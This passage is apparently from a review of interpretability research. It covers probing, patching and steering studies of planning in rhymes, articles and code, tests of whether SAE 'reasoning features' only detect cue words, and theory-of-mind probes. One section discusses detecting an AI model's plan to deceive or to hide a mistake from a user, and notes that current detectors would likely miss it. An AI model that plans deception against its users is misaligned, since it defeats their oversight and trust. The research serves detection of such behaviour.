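A successful probe is not enough to meet the first condition. If a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could probably predict many of its future tokens, even though counting in twos takes no planning. The second condition excludes words that the model writes without first preparing for them. After "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from naming the city. But it would write "is" next with or without that representation. In the carrot couplet, by contrast, the words "like a starving" prepare for "rabbit".

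### Rhyme information at the line break

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked whether open models also represent the coming rhyme at the line break, and whether they use it there. They tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

The first experiment used ordinary text as a control. The models continued 1,200 passages from the Pile, and linear probes were trained to use the current activation to predict a token some distance ahead. Accuracy fell with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than a baseline that uses only how common each token is.

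For the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 1,200 couplets. Ma and Rui deleted the second lines, had each model write its own, and trained probes on 1,000 of the couplets to predict the last word of the new line. That word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break did far better than the eight-token probes on ordinary text. In the largest model of each family, they also did better than probes on the first words of the second line, which are closer to the rhyme. In Gemma-3, the gap in accuracy between the line break and the next token grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters had no clear gap.

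Ordinary text is a loose control, however, because the eighth token of an arbitrary passage could be almost anything, whereas the end of a couplet has to rhyme with the end of the first line. A probe could do well by detecting the sound of "fright" and guessing a common rhyme such as "night". Ma and Rui acknowledge that attention may simply have copied this information from the rhyme word to the line break, without any later computation using it. A closer control would use the same first lines in prompts that ask for unrhymed verse.

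### Where the models read the rhyme

To test whether the models used the information, Ma and Rui used activation patching. They wrote five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They saved an activation from the "fear" run and inserted it at the same token position and layer in the "fright" run. If the model then wrote a line that rhymed with "fear", such as "and hoped that someone would appear", the inserted activation had changed the rhyme. They sampled 20 completions per pair at each layer.

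In Gemma-3-27B, patching the rhyme word in early layers redirected the rhyme, but this lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth and was most effective at layer 33, where it redirected 63% of completions (95% confidence interval 48 to 78%). The rhyme information apparently moves from the word to the line break, and later tokens read it from there.

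No other model Ma and Rui tested behaved this way. The table shows the share of completions that switched to the new rhyme when they patched every layer of a token at once.

| Model | Patching the rhyme word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Probes had also found rhyme information at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, but these models evidently relied on the rhyme word itself. Finding information with a probe therefore did not reliably show that the model used it. General disruption does not explain the effect of patching, at least at the rhyme word, because inserting zeros or an activation from an unrelated sentence there almost never produced the new rhyme. Steering with difference-of-means vectors gave the same pattern across the three largest models.

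Ma and Rui also traced how information about the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Patching the output of any single attention head had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads by how strongly each attends from the line break to the rhyme word. Patching the top three together had almost no effect, but patching the top five redirected 46% of completions.

Path patching, a stricter test, isolates the route from the rhyme word through these heads. Ma and Rui first ran the "fright" prompt with only the rhyme word's activation replaced and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. They then inserted only those outputs into a run of the unmodified prompt, which redirected 57% of completions, or about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Random sets of heads had no effect. Testing the five heads one at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered.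 The 90% figure is rough because it is a ratio of two uncertain numbers from five prompt pairs, and the success of full patching ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs.

### The same rhyme feature in two models

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui had not tested, also uses the line break. They steered 23 models with the difference in mean activation between lines that end in one rhyme and lines that end in another. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model. Steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B.

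They also compared two SAE features that are active on words that rhyme with "night", one from Gemma 2 9B and one from Llama 3.1 8B. The Gemma feature is also active at the line break after the first line of a couplet, but not after the second. The Llama feature is no more active at the line break than on words with a different rhyme. This agrees with the steering results, since Llama could not be steered at the line break.

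The difference between Gemma's two line breaks is some evidence against the information being only passively collected. Both line breaks follow a word ending in "-ight", but the feature is active only where another rhyme has to follow. If the token merely picked up the sound of the preceding word, the feature should be active at both. Steering with the feature can also change the rhyme. When Maar and colleagues steered at the line break from a feature for words like "deep" towards this one, 832 of 1,000 completions of one couplet ended in the new rhyme.

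The comparison with Llama is weaker because it involves one feature from each of two separately trained dictionaries. Llama could represent the coming rhyme through features that the researchers did not examine. The label "words that rhyme with night" is accurate but incomplete, like the living-room label. It doesn't mention that the Gemma feature is active at the line break, which is why the feature is relevant to planning.

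### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Hanna and Ameisen's simplest tests require a model to prepare only one word ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "a" or "an" before it writes "accountant". They collected 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which need "an", and tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it.

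Transcoder features for "accountant" were active before the article and activated other features promoting "an". Setting such features to zero made the correct "an" less likely. When a model had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, whereas boosting random features did not help. Neither zeroing nor multiplying the features had much effect on "a", the more common article, which a model can choose by default.

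Most of the planning features' influence on the article passes through intermediate features. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" direction instead promotes "an" directly, simply because it lies close to the direction for writing "an". When they changed the planning features but held all other features fixed, the effect was much weaker, and boosting the features hurt as often as it helped.

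The model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, in which case choosing "an" would be starting that word rather than planning ahead. Sentences such as "there is 1 dog left" address this possibility, because the verb and the number are unlikely to form a unit. The smaller models often wrote "there are 1 dog", which means they had worked out the number but failed to choose a verb that agreed with it.

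The mechanism did not extend to every similar task. When the model had to choose between "el" and "la" before a Spanish noun, Hanna and Ameisen found few planning features, and changing them had little effect.

Maar and colleagues report article planning in much smaller models. When they steered a model from a question about an elephant towards the answer "whale", it used "an" less often and "a" more often. They found the same kind of shift in all 23 models, the smallest of which has 1 billion parameters. But every question used to compute the direction for "elephant" also called for "an", so the steering vector may have encoded the article as well as the planned noun. Hanna and Ameisen designed their test with fixed features to check this possibility.

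### Whether steered couplets prepare for their rhyme

Couplets require planning over a longer distance, and here the two teams disagree. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 first lines and traced how the models completed the couplets. The models showed little sign of a plan when they began the second line. Near the end of that line, features for an approaching line ending directed attention back to the first line, and the rhyme features there activated similar features in the second line.

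The researchers then suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and activated those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This effect is substantial because the 14-billion-parameter model rhymes correctly only about 60% of the time without steering. The rhyme features therefore meet the condition for forward planning.

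To test backward planning, researchers removed the last word from lines written with and without steering, then asked the model to supply it while still steering towards the new rhyme. If the steered lines had been written to lead up to that rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after them, but it was about equally likely to do so after either kind of line. In a small minority of couplets, the larger models did seem to plan a short phrase. For example, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Steering with such features in children's stories sometimes produced fitting phrases such as "had a recurring dream", but only about 10% of the outputs from the 14-billion-parameter model contained the target word, made sense and had wording adapted to it.

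Maar and colleagues, by contrast, report backward planning in all 23 of their models, including some from the Qwen3 family. They deleted the last word of a finished second line and asked the model to complete the line without seeing the first one. The model restored the original rhyme more often than expected by chance. When the second line had been written under steering towards a new rhyme, the model favoured that rhyme at similar rates.

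Maar and colleagues tested whether the wording of a line favours its rhyme at all, whereas Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the steered wording is better than the original while steering continues. In the second test, strong steering could produce the rhyme regardless of the wording. Hanna and Ameisen also steered only with features found by their search rule, which they say misses many relevant ones. Maar and colleagues used a difference of means, which does not involve selecting features in this way.

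The lack of a filter could also have exaggerated the evidence for backward planning. Lines that end in "night", "light" or "bright" tend to share imagery as well as a sound. A steering vector computed from them could make the model write about light, and "light" would then be a natural last word even if the model had not planned the line from its rhyme. One of the steered lines, "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", fits either explanation.

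The plans in these open models also seem less specific than Haiku's. In one experiment, Maar and colleagues tried to steer towards "light" rather than "night", or the reverse. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma-3-27B.

### The animal in the story

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, had made a broader claim from probes alone. They trained small neural networks with one hidden layer on a model's prompt activations to predict properties of the coming response, such as its length, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, and which of four animals would appear in a story. They counted it as planning when a probe predicted a property clearly better than the baseline.

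The animal probe also beat the baseline when they trained it on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, and tested it on ROCStories, a collection of short stories about everyday events. They took this as evidence that the probe had found a general pattern. However, a story's setting can suggest an animal in either collection. A probe could predict a duck from an opening set by a pond, whether or not the model had already chosen one.

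Dong and colleagues also tested the probes at later points in the response. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this pattern as an overall plan, followed by more local writing and then renewed clarity. But they trained the probes on activations from the prompt, so the dip may only mean that the model represents the animal differently in the middle of a response.

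Hanna and Ameisen repeated the story experiment and added a causal test. They gave each model the first sentence of a story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. On Llama-3 8B, one of the models in the original study, the same type of probe had an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first. For the causal test, they paired prompts that had led to different animals and replaced all the activations at the last token of one prompt with those from the other.

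The other story's animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and more than 70% of stories kept their original animal. The wording before the animal was also generic. One story introduced "a small, curious fox", and those adjectives would suit many animals. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning is unlikely here, although they note that patching had more effect on Llama-3 8B than on the Qwen models.

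### Why one failed patch is inconclusive

A small calculation shows how patching can miss information that a model uses. Suppose a model chooses a rhyme by adding a signal $r$ from the rhyme word and a signal $b$ from the line break, each of which is +1 for "fright" and −1 for "fear". Let the total be

$$0.6\,r + 0.4\,b$$

with a positive total producing a rhyme for "fright". Without patching, the total is 1. Patching the line break gives $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$, so the rhyme stays the same, and the line break appears irrelevant even though it supplies 40% of the signal. Patching the rhyme word gives $-0.6 + 0.4 = -0.2$ and changes the rhyme.

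Stronger steering can reveal some of what patching misses. Moving $b$ by 1.5 times the difference between the two prompts takes it from 1 to −2, and the total becomes −0.2. Ma and Rui steered at this strength and still found no effect at the line break in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. If those models use the line break at all, they probably rely on it much less than in this example.

Gemma-3-27B can get the rhyme from either the rhyme word or the line break. Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from attending to the rhyme word, the line break, or both. The model still rhymed and planned well when they blocked only one, but not when they blocked both. Blocking only the line break could therefore have led to the conclusion that it played no part.

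The story experiment has the same limitation. Hanna and Ameisen replaced every layer at one token, but later tokens could still attend to the first sentence of the original story. If that sentence suggested the animal, the model could have recovered it from there. The result shows that the patched token does not determine the animal on its own. Ruling out a plan more generally would also require patching or blocking the other tokens that could carry it.

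### Planning and improvising in code

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, used SAE features to look for planning in Gemma-2-2B. Under their definition, a planning feature must promote a token that comes later in the output. Suppressing the feature early must change the next token and at least one other token before the later one, and must remove that later token from the output.

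They first gave the instruction-tuned model the carrot couplet, which it completed with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met the criteria. Features for "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write that word, so the researchers think the model improvised. This was a single prompt, but it shows that a model can write an acceptable rhyme without the mechanism found in Haiku.

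The same model did seem to plan in some programming tasks. One task was to sort pairs of values by the second value in each pair. The correct code uses the number 1 to select that value, because Python counts from zero. A feature for "1" was already active several tokens earlier, when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and failed the task.

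Of 60 tasks that the instruction-tuned model solved, 13 were classified as planning and 11 as improvisation, with no clear rule separating the two groups. The other 36 received no label. In some ambiguous cases the later token already appeared in the prompt, and in others suppressing the features made the model produce nonsense. The criteria do not require a comparison with suppressing unrelated features, so some of the 13 planning cases may reflect disruption rather than the loss of a plan.

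The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. In one failure, it had features for both the correct continuation and an incorrect one, and suppressing the incorrect one made it answer correctly. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. They selected all 24 tasks because the tuned model could solve them, so the planning tasks may also have been harder.

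### From rhymes to goals

Rhymes suit these experiments because the researcher knows what kind of word to look for, roughly where it will appear, and which word in the prompt determines it. A goal such as hiding a mistake from a user has no such target word. Many different sentences could serve that goal, and the prompt may not mention it.

The evidence so far suggests that methods for finding one kind of plan will not necessarily find another. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads that carry much of the rhyme information but contribute little when the model answers questions. Hanna and Ameisen also found different mechanisms for articles and couplets. They suggest that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with tasks that are common and matter most for predicting text. Failure to find planning in couplets is therefore weak evidence about whether a model plans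 to deceive, and a detector built on couplets would probably not detect a plan to deceive.

Maar and colleagues point to a case that is somewhat closer to having a goal. When researchers nudge a model towards a wrong answer, it often writes reasoning that justifies that answer. The answer shapes the text leading up to it, as a planned rhyme would. But the suggested answer is usually in the prompt, so the model can refer back to it without forming a goal of its own.

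To study hidden goals, Hanna and Ameisen propose finding a direction for a broader action, such as making a particular suggestion, and tracing which features contribute to it. They would find this direction with a probe or a difference of means, so the direction could still track a surface cue. Researchers would also have to distinguish features that represent the goal from features that only fire on phrases about planning.

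Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters, but planning ability increased with model size, so the result is limited reassurance about larger models. They also suspect that ordinary training does little to encourage planning, because a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" still sees the correct "an" before it predicts the noun. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own words, so an early mistake can spoil the rest of the answer. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models generally scored higher on their rhyme-planning measures than their base versions did. This fits the training explanation, but the comparison does not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the rest of instruction tuning.

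## Features said to represent reasoning: testing them with inserted words and paraphrases

Unlike a planned rhyme, reasoning has no target word, so most searches for "reasoning features" have used contrastive selection, which picks features that are more active on step-by-step solutions (chains of thought) than on other text. But a feature that only detects a word common in chains of thought would also stand out in this comparison. Models that reason at length before answering, such as DeepSeek-R1, often write "wait", "but" and "first".

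In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features chosen in this way respond to reasoning or to the words that usually accompany it. None of the features they examined met their criteria for a reasoning feature.

### How earlier studies chose their features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, deliberately used vocabulary to look for reasoning features. They compared DeepSeek-R1's solutions with reference solutions to the same problems and picked ten words that R1 used much more often, hypothesising that such words mark the moments when the model reasons. Their measure, ReasonScore, ranks features by how much of their activity falls within a few tokens of these words, and favours features that respond to many of the ten. They applied it to an SAE with 65,536 features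 for a Llama model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1. They examined the top 200 features by hand and judged that 46 tracked uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

In *Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 write 100 solutions twice, once in words and once in symbols, and kept the features that differed most between the two versions. This removes features for punctuation that both versions share, such as commas. It would also remove a feature that tracked reasoning regardless of format, because both versions contain the reasoning.

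Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, compared prompts containing three worked solutions with prompts containing only the problem. Copying feature values from runs with the worked solutions into runs without them made the correct answer more likely in Pythia-2.8B, but had no reliable effect in the much smaller Pythia-70M. Randomly chosen features also carried useful information, so they concluded that this information was widely distributed. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) objects that Chen et al. trained a separate SAE for each kind of prompt, which makes the two sets of feature values hard to compare.

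Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, found directions for reasoning behaviours without an SAE. They used GPT-4o to label the passages in which a model expressed uncertainty, tested an example or backtracked (abandoned one approach for another), then computed a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour. Adding a direction made the behaviour more frequent on new tasks, and subtracting it made the behaviour rarer.

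### The case from steering

The strongest evidence for the earlier claims comes from steering. Galichin and colleagues steered with individual features and took the majority vote of four answers. The best feature raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 53.3% to 66.7%. The largest gains on two other benchmarks were from 93.2% to 95.4% on MATH-500 and from 50% to 54% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Six of the seven features with published scores raised accuracy on all three benchmarks.

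These gains are less certain than they look. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the largest gain amounts to four more correct answers. The researchers first tried all 46 features on MATH-500, where eight lowered accuracy by up to 4 points, and carried forward the nine that helped most. They compared the results with the unsteered model, not with random features. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) does include that control, and reports that steering with a feature for conversational behaviour improved accuracy on Countdown, a number puzzle, compared with randomly selected features.

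In the study by Li and colleagues, the gains were mostly between 1 and 5 points, and two of the three models did not improve on MATH problems. A version of the method without an SAE did about as well, so the gains did not depend on finding individual features.

Ma and colleagues offer another explanation for such results. A feature that only represents "wait" could make the model write "wait" more often, and the model would then recheck its work because that is what usually follows the word. Steering would improve accuracy even though the feature didn't represent reasoning. This explanation works best where steering lengthens the answer, but the feature with the largest gain on AIME shortened the model's reasoning from an average of 12,400 tokens to 12,000.

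Galichin and colleagues also have evidence that their features are more than word detectors. They trained SAEs on the original Llama model and on its reasoning version, using ordinary text and reasoning text, and counted two features as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. With reasoning text, the original model's SAE had a match for only 4% of the 46 features, compared with 51 to 60% for the reasoning model. The original model had read the same words, such as "wait", so a word detector should have appeared there too. However, they acknowledge that training could have rotated a direction without changing what it represents, and the threshold could then miss a feature that the original model already had.

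### Three criteria and a ranking

Ma and colleagues require three things of a genuine reasoning feature. It must be reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text. It must not activate on ordinary text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning. And its activation should stay about the same when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

They found candidates by contrastive selection, as earlier studies had. One set of reasoning texts came from solutions to difficult mathematics problems and another from answers to general questions. The ordinary text came from the Pile. They cut every text to 64 tokens, recorded each feature's highest activation in it, and ranked the features by Cohen's d:

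$$d = \frac{\text{mean on reasoning text} - \text{mean on ordinary text}}{\text{pooled standard deviation}}$$

If a feature's highest activation averages 12 on reasoning text and 8 on ordinary text, with a standard deviation of 5, then Cohen's d is 0.8, which by convention is a large effect. The study took the 100 highest-ranked features in each of 22 configurations, covering six models. Each configuration was a combination of model, layer, set of reasoning texts and ranking method.

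In the 14 main configurations, the top 100 features had an average d of 0.68 to 1.04. If the activations followed a bell curve, the AUROC would be about 0.68 to 0.77, so the typical candidate was a weak detector of reasoning text even before the harder tests. The ranking also depended heavily on the subject. In the Gemma-3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for mathematics were also in the top 100 for general questions.

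### A few inserted words

For the second criterion, Ma and colleagues listed the tokens on which each feature was most active in the reasoning texts. They inserted a few of these tokens into 500 ordinary passages, for example by placing three at the start, and compared the feature's activation on these passages with its activation on 500 passages without insertions. They tried eight ways of inserting the tokens and kept the one with the largest effect. The table shows how many of the top 100 features for mathematics had each size of effect in four of the models.

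| Model and layer | Large (d ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | 66 | 9 | 14 | 11 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning Llama-8B, layer 19 | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 13 | 2 | 18 | 36 | 44 |

Inserted tokens activated between 45% and 90% of the candidate features across the main configurations, and between 43% and 96% when the additional models and ranking methods were included. *The Tell-Tale Norm* (2026), which did not insert words, similarly reports that reasoning-related SAE features in several model families were most active on much the same connecting words.

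The percentages include candidates with small effects. With 500 passages in each group, chance would rarely produce a d of 0.2, even after choosing the best of eight methods, so the small effects are probably real. But a d of 0.2 means that a passage with inserted tokens gives a higher activation than one without them only about 56% of the time. Between 23% and 66% of candidates show large effects in the main configurations, and no more than 8% do in the two Gemma-2 models.

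The inserted tokens also did not always reproduce the activation found on real reasoning. In Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, they raised the average activation from 417 on ordinary text to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, less than half the 144 on reasoning text. A few very active features probably dominate the average, while the tokens alone do not fully activate many of the others.

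### Feature 491

Ma and colleagues ran a harder test on the features that hardly responded to inserted tokens. For each feature, Gemini 3 Pro examined the passages that activated it most and proposed a pattern that the feature might be detecting. Gemini then wrote ordinary passages containing the pattern and paraphrases of the reasoning without it. An ordinary passage counted against the feature if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning, and a paraphrase did if it produced less than a twentieth. The search ended once Gemini had three counterexamples of each kind, or after ten rounds.

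Feature 491, from layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B, is a typical case. It was most active on passages in which the writer plans an answer, such as one that opens a discussion of AI ethics by listing what to consider. According to Gemini's analysis, the feature detects the template "To [goal], I need to [action]", along with its punctuation and words such as "First". The feature was also strongly active on passages about brewing tea, arranging a bookshelf and invisible ink that used the template. It was nearly inactive on paraphrases that made the original points about AI ethics and multilingual software without the template.

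But these counterexamples are weaker than they seem, because a feature for planning an answer could reasonably be active on the passage about tea and inactive on the paraphrase about multilingual software. In the tea passage, the writer mentions needing to consider the water temperature and identify the type of leaves, which is a simple kind of planning. The software paraphrase states a conclusion (that translation alone is not enough) and leaves out the original's description of how the writer will approach the question.

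The evidence is clearer for feature 4010, from the same model and layer. It responds to "First, I need to", and it was about equally active when the phrase began a mathematical solution and when it began a passage about wiping a table. When Gemini reworded the solution as adding 2 marbles to 7, the feature was nearly inactive even though the arithmetic was still there.

Ma and colleagues tested 248 features this way in the main configurations, and Gemini classified none of them as a genuine reasoning feature. The additional configurations produced none either.

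### Why a sparsity penalty favours a stable cue

Ma and colleagues also prove a theorem about why an SAE might keep the cue and lose the rest. They model the activation on a reasoning text as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a stable cue such as "wait", which has the same strength $a$ in every text. The vector $g$ represents whatever varies between pieces of reasoning, such as the phrasing and the choice of steps. It is spread randomly and evenly over $k-1$ other directions, and $b$ sets its overall size. The SAE's dictionary contains exactly these $k$ perpendicular directions, so without a penalty on active features it could reconstruct the activation perfectly.

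With a penalty $\lambda$, the best code moves every entry towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and sets any entry smaller than that to zero. If the penalty is 0.4, a cue of size 1 shrinks to 0.8. When $b = 1$, the varied part has the same overall size as the cue, but it is divided among many entries. With 25 directions, a typical entry is $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$, which the penalty reduces to zero. With 100 directions, a typical entry is 0.1, and only unusually large entries remain.

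The theorem gives an upper bound on how much of the varied part's energy, or squared length, the code recovers on average. For $b = 1$ it is

$$u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}, \qquad \text{bound} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}$$

| Directions in the varied part | u | Upper bound on recovered energy | Exact average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

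The exact averages, calculated with a formula in the proof, show an even greater loss than the bound does. The cue, by comparison, keeps $0.8^2 = 0.64$ of its energy. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs.

The calculation is correct, but it depends heavily on the assumption that $g$ averages to zero, which makes the cue the only thing the reasoning texts have in common. A difference of means between these texts and texts without the cue would also point along $v_1$, so the problem is not limited to SAEs. If the model did have a stable direction for reasoning, of size 1, it would survive the penalty just as the cue does. The theorem explains what happens if reasoning has no such direction, but it can't show that any real model lacks one.

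The assumption of a perfect, fixed dictionary could mislead in either direction. A real SAE learns its dictionary and might learn features for common patterns of reasoning, which it could represent more sparsely as a result. It might also learn no features for them, as seems to have happened with harmful requests in the SAE trained on web text. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of how SAEs learn.

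### How strict the tests are

A feature can fail the paraphrase test because of a handful of passages written specifically to cause errors, and few detectors of any kind would pass such a test. Ma and colleagues did not run the same procedure on features for simpler concepts, such as a topic or a programming language, so it is hard to say how surprising a score of zero is. If well-established features also failed, the result would be more informative about single SAE features in general than about reasoning.

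The short texts probably influenced which features became candidates, because the first 64 tokens of a solution mostly restate the problem and announce an approach, while checking and backtracking tend to come later. That would explain why so many candidates responded to phrases that announce a plan. Ma and colleagues used the SAE that Galichin and colleagues had trained but selected features by Cohen's d instead of ReasonScore, so their results cast doubt on the 46 hand-checked features without testing them directly.

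Recognising reasoning is also different from doing it. In these tests the models read solutions that other models had written. A feature that helps a model work out an answer could be inactive when the model reads another model's solution.

Ma and colleagues' own steering experiment doesn't settle the matter. They steered Gemma-3-12B with its top three features for mathematics, at a single strength, and accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. They describe the changes as minimal in their abstract, but 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the steering must have disrupted the model's answers. The experiment doesn't show whether weaker steering would have helped.

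They acknowledge that a group of features might track reasoning even if no single feature does. Chen and colleagues found useful information spread across many features, which makes this a serious possibility. One could train a probe on many features at once and test it with the same insertions and paraphrases.

### Backtracking without the word "wait"

*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) suggests that part of the problem is that these SAEs encode one token at a time. It compares them with SAEs whose features describe a whole chunk of text, using some passages that keep a reasoning relation but lose its verbal cues, and others that keep the cues but lose the relation. With the cues removed, the best backtracking feature in a chunk-level SAE still detected 66% of the passages. The token-level SAEs detected less than 5%, which agrees with Ma and colleagues. A single feature can evidently survive rewording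 much better than the features they tested.

*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) describes a steering vector, computed from a base model's activations, that makes the reasoning version of the model backtrack. The paper measures how directly the vector promotes each word in the output and finds that it does not favour backtracking words such as "wait". Vectors from later layers do favour them, but are less effective for steering. This shows that a direction can control backtracking without simply promoting the words that go with it. However, the vector is not an SAE feature, so the result doesn't support the claim that the SAE features that failed the tests represent reasoning.

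Words such as "wait" may also be part of the reasoning. *Oops, Wait* (2026) found that "wait" often appears near a sudden jump in the probability of an answer. According to *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026), a word such as "wait" or "hmm" follows at least half of the answers a model proposes partway through its reasoning, but only roughly 2% or fewer of its final answers. Steering along a direction for the model's confidence changed the probability of these words.

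A feature that activates on "wait" might track low confidence as well as the word. Inserting "wait" into ordinary text cannot separate the two, because the word itself may lead the model to predict a correction. A better test would compare the feature's activation on a "wait" that introduces a correction with its activation on "wait" in a sentence about waiting for a bus.

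## False beliefs: whether a "theory of mind" direction is about minds

Many features labelled as reasoning turned out to be narrower than their labels. A direction can also be broader than its label, and one example comes from research on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want.

Psychologists usually test theory of mind with the false-belief task. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The person being tested must say where Sally will look for the marble when she returns. The right answer is the basket, because Sally didn't see the move. Someone who answers "the box" has given the marble's actual location instead of the place where Sally believes it is.

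Language models can solve the standard version, but such stories are common in their training text, so a model may only have memorised the plot. A model that had done so would still answer "the basket" if the box were made of glass and Sally could see the marble when she returned. *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) cites a test that varied who entered, left, spoke and moved objects. On stories chosen to be difficult for the models, GPT-4o was right 9% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B was never right. The paper adds that adults sometimes fail on altered stories too.

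Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open models on 192 passages that varied which location came first and which came last. In 14 models, the preferred location clearly depended on whether the character had seen the object move. The best models were right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people and 50% for guessing. None of the 41 is close to the current frontier. Both models and people attributed false beliefs more readily when the passage ended with what the character "thinks" than with where he looks.

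### Probes for two points of view

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked inside Mistral-7B-Instruct for separate representations of what a character believes and what is true. They used BigToM, a set of short stories. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The researchers added a statement about the pitcher's contents to the end of the story and gave the statement two labels.

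| Story | Statement | True according to Noor | True in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | Almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Noor sees the swap | Oat milk | No | No |
| Noor does not see it | Almond milk | No | Yes |
| Noor does not see it | Oat milk | Yes | No |

They trained a logistic regression on the output of each attention head at the last token. Many heads predicted whether the statement was actually true. Most heads predicted Noor's belief no better than chance, but a group in the middle layers reached over 80% accuracy.

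This result is harder to get than it looks. Let $a$ be +1 if the statement names the actual contents and −1 if not, and let $s$ be +1 if Noor saw the swap and −1 if not. Noor considers the statement true when $a$ and $s$ have the same sign. If a head encoded only $a$ and $s$, each along its own direction, the four cases would form the corners of a rectangle, with the two "yes" cases at opposite corners. No straight line separates the "yes" cases from the "no" cases, and the best linear rule gets three of the four right, or 75%. An accuracy above 80% therefore suggests that some heads represent the combination of $a$ and $s$, although selecting the best of about a thousand heads always overstates its accuracy somewhat.

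Then, while the model answered questions about the stories, Zhu and colleagues steered the heads whose probes did best. The last column of the table gives the share of stories for which the model answered both versions correctly.

| Direction added to Mistral-7B | Character saw the change | Character did not see it | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
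| Towards "true according to the character" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| Away from "true in fact" | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Towards "true according to the character but false in fact" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

The probe could decode the character's belief, but the direction for that belief had no useful effect. As with rhymes, a probe can find information at a place where changing it doesn't affect the output.

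The last direction doubled accuracy on false beliefs. It comes from a probe that distinguishes all four rows of the first table, and it points towards the row where Noor misses the swap and the statement names the oat milk. Adding it might simply make the model favour the original contents, whatever Noor saw. Mistral strongly favours the actual contents, so a push the other way could reveal an existing sensitivity to what Noor saw. The results for a second model, DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat, fit this explanation. Its accuracy rose from 0.47 to 0.74 on false beliefs but fell from 0.73 to 0.63 on true ones, and the share of stories with both answers right hardly changed (0.37 to 0.38).

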